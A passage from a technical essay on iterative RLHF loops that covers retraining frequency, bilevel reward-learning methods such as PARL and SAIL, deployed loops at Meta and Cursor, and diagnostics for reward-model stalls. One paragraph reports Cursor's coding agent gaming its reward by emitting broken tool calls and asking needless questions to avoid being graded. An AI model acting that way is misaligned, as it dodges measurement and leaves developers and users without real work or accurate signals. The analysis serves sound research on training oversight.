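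A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a developer can label 10,000 pairs and wants to raise η from 0 to 10 in R equal steps, labelling 10,000/R pairs from the current policy before each step. Suppose also that a comparison's value falls by a factor of e for each unit that η rises after it is collected, which is roughly the worst case that the likelihood-ratio bound allows for rewards between 0 and 1. The table shows how much information remains for the final policy, measured in comparisons.

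| Rounds | Labels per round | Keeping only the latest round | Keeping all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 271 | 313 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 368 | 582 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 951 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 995 |

With a single round, nearly all the labels describe responses that the final policy no longer gives. If the developer discards old data, ten rounds work best, and more frequent updates leave each batch too small. If the developer keeps it, more frequent updates always help, though hardly at all beyond a hundred rounds.

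The calculation leaves out training noise and the practical difficulties that made continuous collection so unpleasant for Ziegler and colleagues, such as checking annotators' labels before the reward model learns from them. The best retraining frequency in practice therefore depends heavily on engineering, and real systems differ widely. A round took about a week for Claude and Llama 2, while Asghari and colleagues updated the policy and the reward model after every 64 simulated labels.

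Labels also need to arrive at a steady rate if the policy keeps training while they are collected. Christiano and colleagues suspect that uneven labelling concentrated some labels in narrow parts of the task. In one of their robotics runs, progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual schedule. A developer could avoid this by tying the pace of policy training to the pace of labelling, for example by pausing optimisation whenever the policy reaches a set KL divergence from where it was at the last batch of labels.

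A developer can also limit how many trusted labels each round uses. *AERO* (2026) sends a pair to a trusted source for labeling only if the reward models in an ensemble disagree about it. The ensemble labels the other pairs. Its labels help train the policy but never the ensemble, because training a reward model on its own predictions would gradually corrupt its estimates.

The scalar model from dual control shows why. Suppose the belief about θ has mean m and variance 4, and the controller plays u = 1 and records its own prediction m as though it were a measurement. Bayes' rule then leaves the mean unchanged but cuts the variance to 0.8, so the controller becomes much more certain without gaining any information about θ.

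### Methods that account for the policy's effect on its data

Ordinary retraining fits the reward model as if the comparisons did not depend on it. Bilevel methods include that dependence. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, treat reward learning as the outer problem and policy optimisation as the inner one. If π_r is the optimal policy for the reward r, the outer problem is to maximise

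G(r) = E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))], with both responses drawn from π_r.

Changing r affects G in two ways. It changes how well the reward model predicts the labels on the present pairs, and it changes the policy and therefore which pairs appear. Ordinary fitting accounts for only the first effect. To calculate the second, the algorithm works out how the optimal policy responds to a small change in the reward by differentiating the condition for an optimal policy. This requires the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives.

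Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that walked, opened a door or pressed a button, with artificial teachers that sometimes made mistakes. Their algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples than two established preference-learning algorithms. In the door task, it had learned to open the door when one of those algorithms was still stuck. They also proved that the average squared gradient of the outer objective falls as 1/T, so the method approaches a stationary point, which is not necessarily the true reward. The proof assumes exact gradients and a unique optimal policy.

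Inverting such a matrix is infeasible for a language model with billions of parameters. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, avoid it with the same substitution as DPO, which turns the two problems into one. Let F be the log-probability that the policy's implied reward assigns to the observed label. The gradient is then

DPO's gradient + E[F · ∇ log(π(y⁺ | x) π(y⁻ | x))].

The second term makes the policy more likely to generate pairs with a high F. If the implied reward is well calibrated, the average of F for a pair is minus the entropy of its label, so the term favours pairs whose labels are easy to predict. A pair with equal rewards has an average F of −0.69. A pair with a reward gap of 3 has a higher average, −0.19, but its label carries only 18% as much information about the gap as the equal pair's label does. Ding and colleagues argue that the term leads to more diverse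 pairs and efficient exploration. This is partly right, because the term discourages pairs of identical responses, whose labels are random. But it also discourages pairs of different responses with similar rewards, which are often the most useful.

Given its objective, a bilevel method of this kind would aim for the optimal θ in the earlier coin example, which makes the outcome easier to predict, rather than the stable θ that ordinary retraining reaches. Easier prediction may not produce a better policy. Gauthier and colleagues instead put the policy in the outer problem, so their outer objective does measure the policy's reward, though only under the retrained model.

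Ding and colleagues tried three versions, which mix different amounts and kinds of new data into an existing preference dataset. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the one the dataset marked as better. They measured the extra training time on a smaller model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Added responses | Labels on them | Extra training time | Win rate, Phi-3 (3.8B) | Win rate, Llama-3 (8B) |
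|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | None | – | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| SAIL-DDP | From the dataset | The policy | 12% | 40.9% | 36.4% |
| SAIL-DPP | From the policy | The policy | 86% | 46.7% | 50.4% |
| SAIL-DPR | From the policy | A fixed reward model | 189% | 42.3% | 47.2% |

The last two versions produced large gains, but these provide little evidence about the RLHF loop because no version collected new human labels. The main baseline was offline DPO, and a comparison with ordinary iterated DPO would have shown how much the extra gradient term contributes beyond fresh responses. In the small-model tests, training became unstable when self-labelled pairs exceeded about 30% of the mixture, which gives some support to AERO's more cautious rule. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) extends SAIL to unreliable annotators by training against the worst labelling behavior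 within a set distance of the expected behavior.

### Loops that run on real users

Meta's social chat models are the largest documented case. Nie and colleagues deployed eight versions after the public launch in July 2024 and compared each with a baseline in a seven-day randomised test. Seven of the eight increased both the breadth of users' engagement, by up to 8.8%, and its depth, by up to 19.4%. Over the whole project, the models' instruction-following rate rose from 59.2% to 84.8%.

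To keep the data varied, the developers removed near-duplicate prompts and limited any one character to 3% of conversations. The second response in a pair could come from a pool of different policies or from prompts that told a model to rewrite the answer. In control terms, this variety supplies excitation from outside the loop. The developers also filtered pairs by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model would not learn to judge responses by those features.

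These results show that a large company can run the loop for many rounds without an obvious collapse. They don't show which part of the process was responsible for this, because each version could differ from the last in its data, reward models and training methods. The tests also can't show whether the reward models learned what users would endorse on reflection, because engagement was the goal.

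Cursor runs a much faster loop for its coding agent, Composer. It turns users' interactions with the deployed model into a training signal and produces a new checkpoint every five hours, so the data always come from a recent policy. The reported gains in real use are modest. According to a summary of Cursor's post on daily.dev, the agent's edits survived 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

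The same summary describes two ways the policy exploited its reward. It learned to emit broken tool calls, which spared it negative rewards, and to ask unnecessary questions instead of making edits. In both cases the policy avoided being measured instead of getting better at the task. Fresh on-policy data can't correct this by itself, because the bad behavior never receives a bad grade. Developers have to notice which outcomes get no reward and assign one.

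A loop is much safer when something outside it can check the answers. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model attempted a fixed set of planning tasks, and the researchers trained each generation on the previous one's validated solutions. By the fifth generation, performance had more than doubled in every domain. Unlike a learned reward model, a validator remains correct however far the policy moves. The paper warns that when users select the outputs, the next model in effect trains on an implicit reward that developers may struggle to control.

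### How would a developer notice that the loop has stalled?

A rising reward-model score shows only that optimisation is working. To check whether the reward model is still learning from the labels, a developer can start by measuring the share of pairs whose two responses differ in substance. A developer can also measure how evenly the differences between responses are spread across the directions in a feature space, as Zhang and colleagues did for DEPO and plain DPO.

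The developer should also track the share of labels that the reward model predicts with, say, more than 95% confidence. A label predicted at 95% carries about a fifth as much information about the reward gap as one predicted at 50%. This share can mislead on its own, because a policy that always repeats itself produces pairs of identical responses, and the reward model gives each of those pairs a 50% prediction. A low share could therefore result from a collapse in diversity rather than from many close comparisons between different responses.

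Accuracy on fresh pairs needs equal care. The developer should record the reward model's predictions before it trains on the new labels. Even then, a drop like the one Anthropic saw on pairs from newer policies is ambiguous. The reward model may be getting worse, or the pairs may be getting harder. Labelling some pairs twice helps to tell these apart. If two randomly chosen annotators agree on a fraction a of pairs, no reward model can predict single labels with an accuracy above

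½ + ½√(2a − 1).

For a = 0.62, the ceiling is about 74%. A reward model that reaches 72% therefore has almost nothing left to learn from such pairs, but one that reaches 60% may still have a lot.

A reward model can also fail despite high accuracy on fresh pairs. In the earlier example, the reward model that penalises length predicted labels on the trapped policy's pairs about as well as possible. On different answers drawn evenly from the reference policy, it would be right only 37% of the time, when 78% is achievable.

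It is worth setting aside a few hundred comparisons between reference responses, and never training on them, to check whether retraining has reduced the reward model's accuracy. With 500 pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is about 2 percentage points, small enough to detect a serious decline. Comparisons from earlier policies belong in the set too, since the reference policy may rarely produce the behavior that a later policy learned to avoid.

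The reward model also predicts how often people will prefer the new policy to an old one, and a developer can check this prediction directly. Anthropic's researchers found that their policies improved but that crowdworkers' preferences did not match the reward models' predictions.

| Observation | Likely problem | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Most pairs are nearly identical | The policy has narrowed | Add responses from the reference policy or older policies |
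| Pairs differ, but most labels are nearly certain | One response in each pair is too weak | Compare responses of similar quality |
| Accuracy on fresh pairs is far below the ceiling | The policy has outrun the reward model | Collect more labels before optimising further |
| Accuracy is high on fresh pairs and falls on reference pairs | Forgetting, a reward model that is too simple, or a change in annotators' tastes | Relabel some of the reference pairs |
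| People prefer the new policy much less often than predicted | Overoptimisation | Return to an earlier policy and retrain the reward model |

Relabelling old pairs narrows down the causes in the fourth row. If annotators give the same labels as before, their tastes have not changed, and the developer should restore old comparisons to the training data or try a larger reward model. If they now choose differently, restoring the old labels would teach the reward model preferences that people no longer have.
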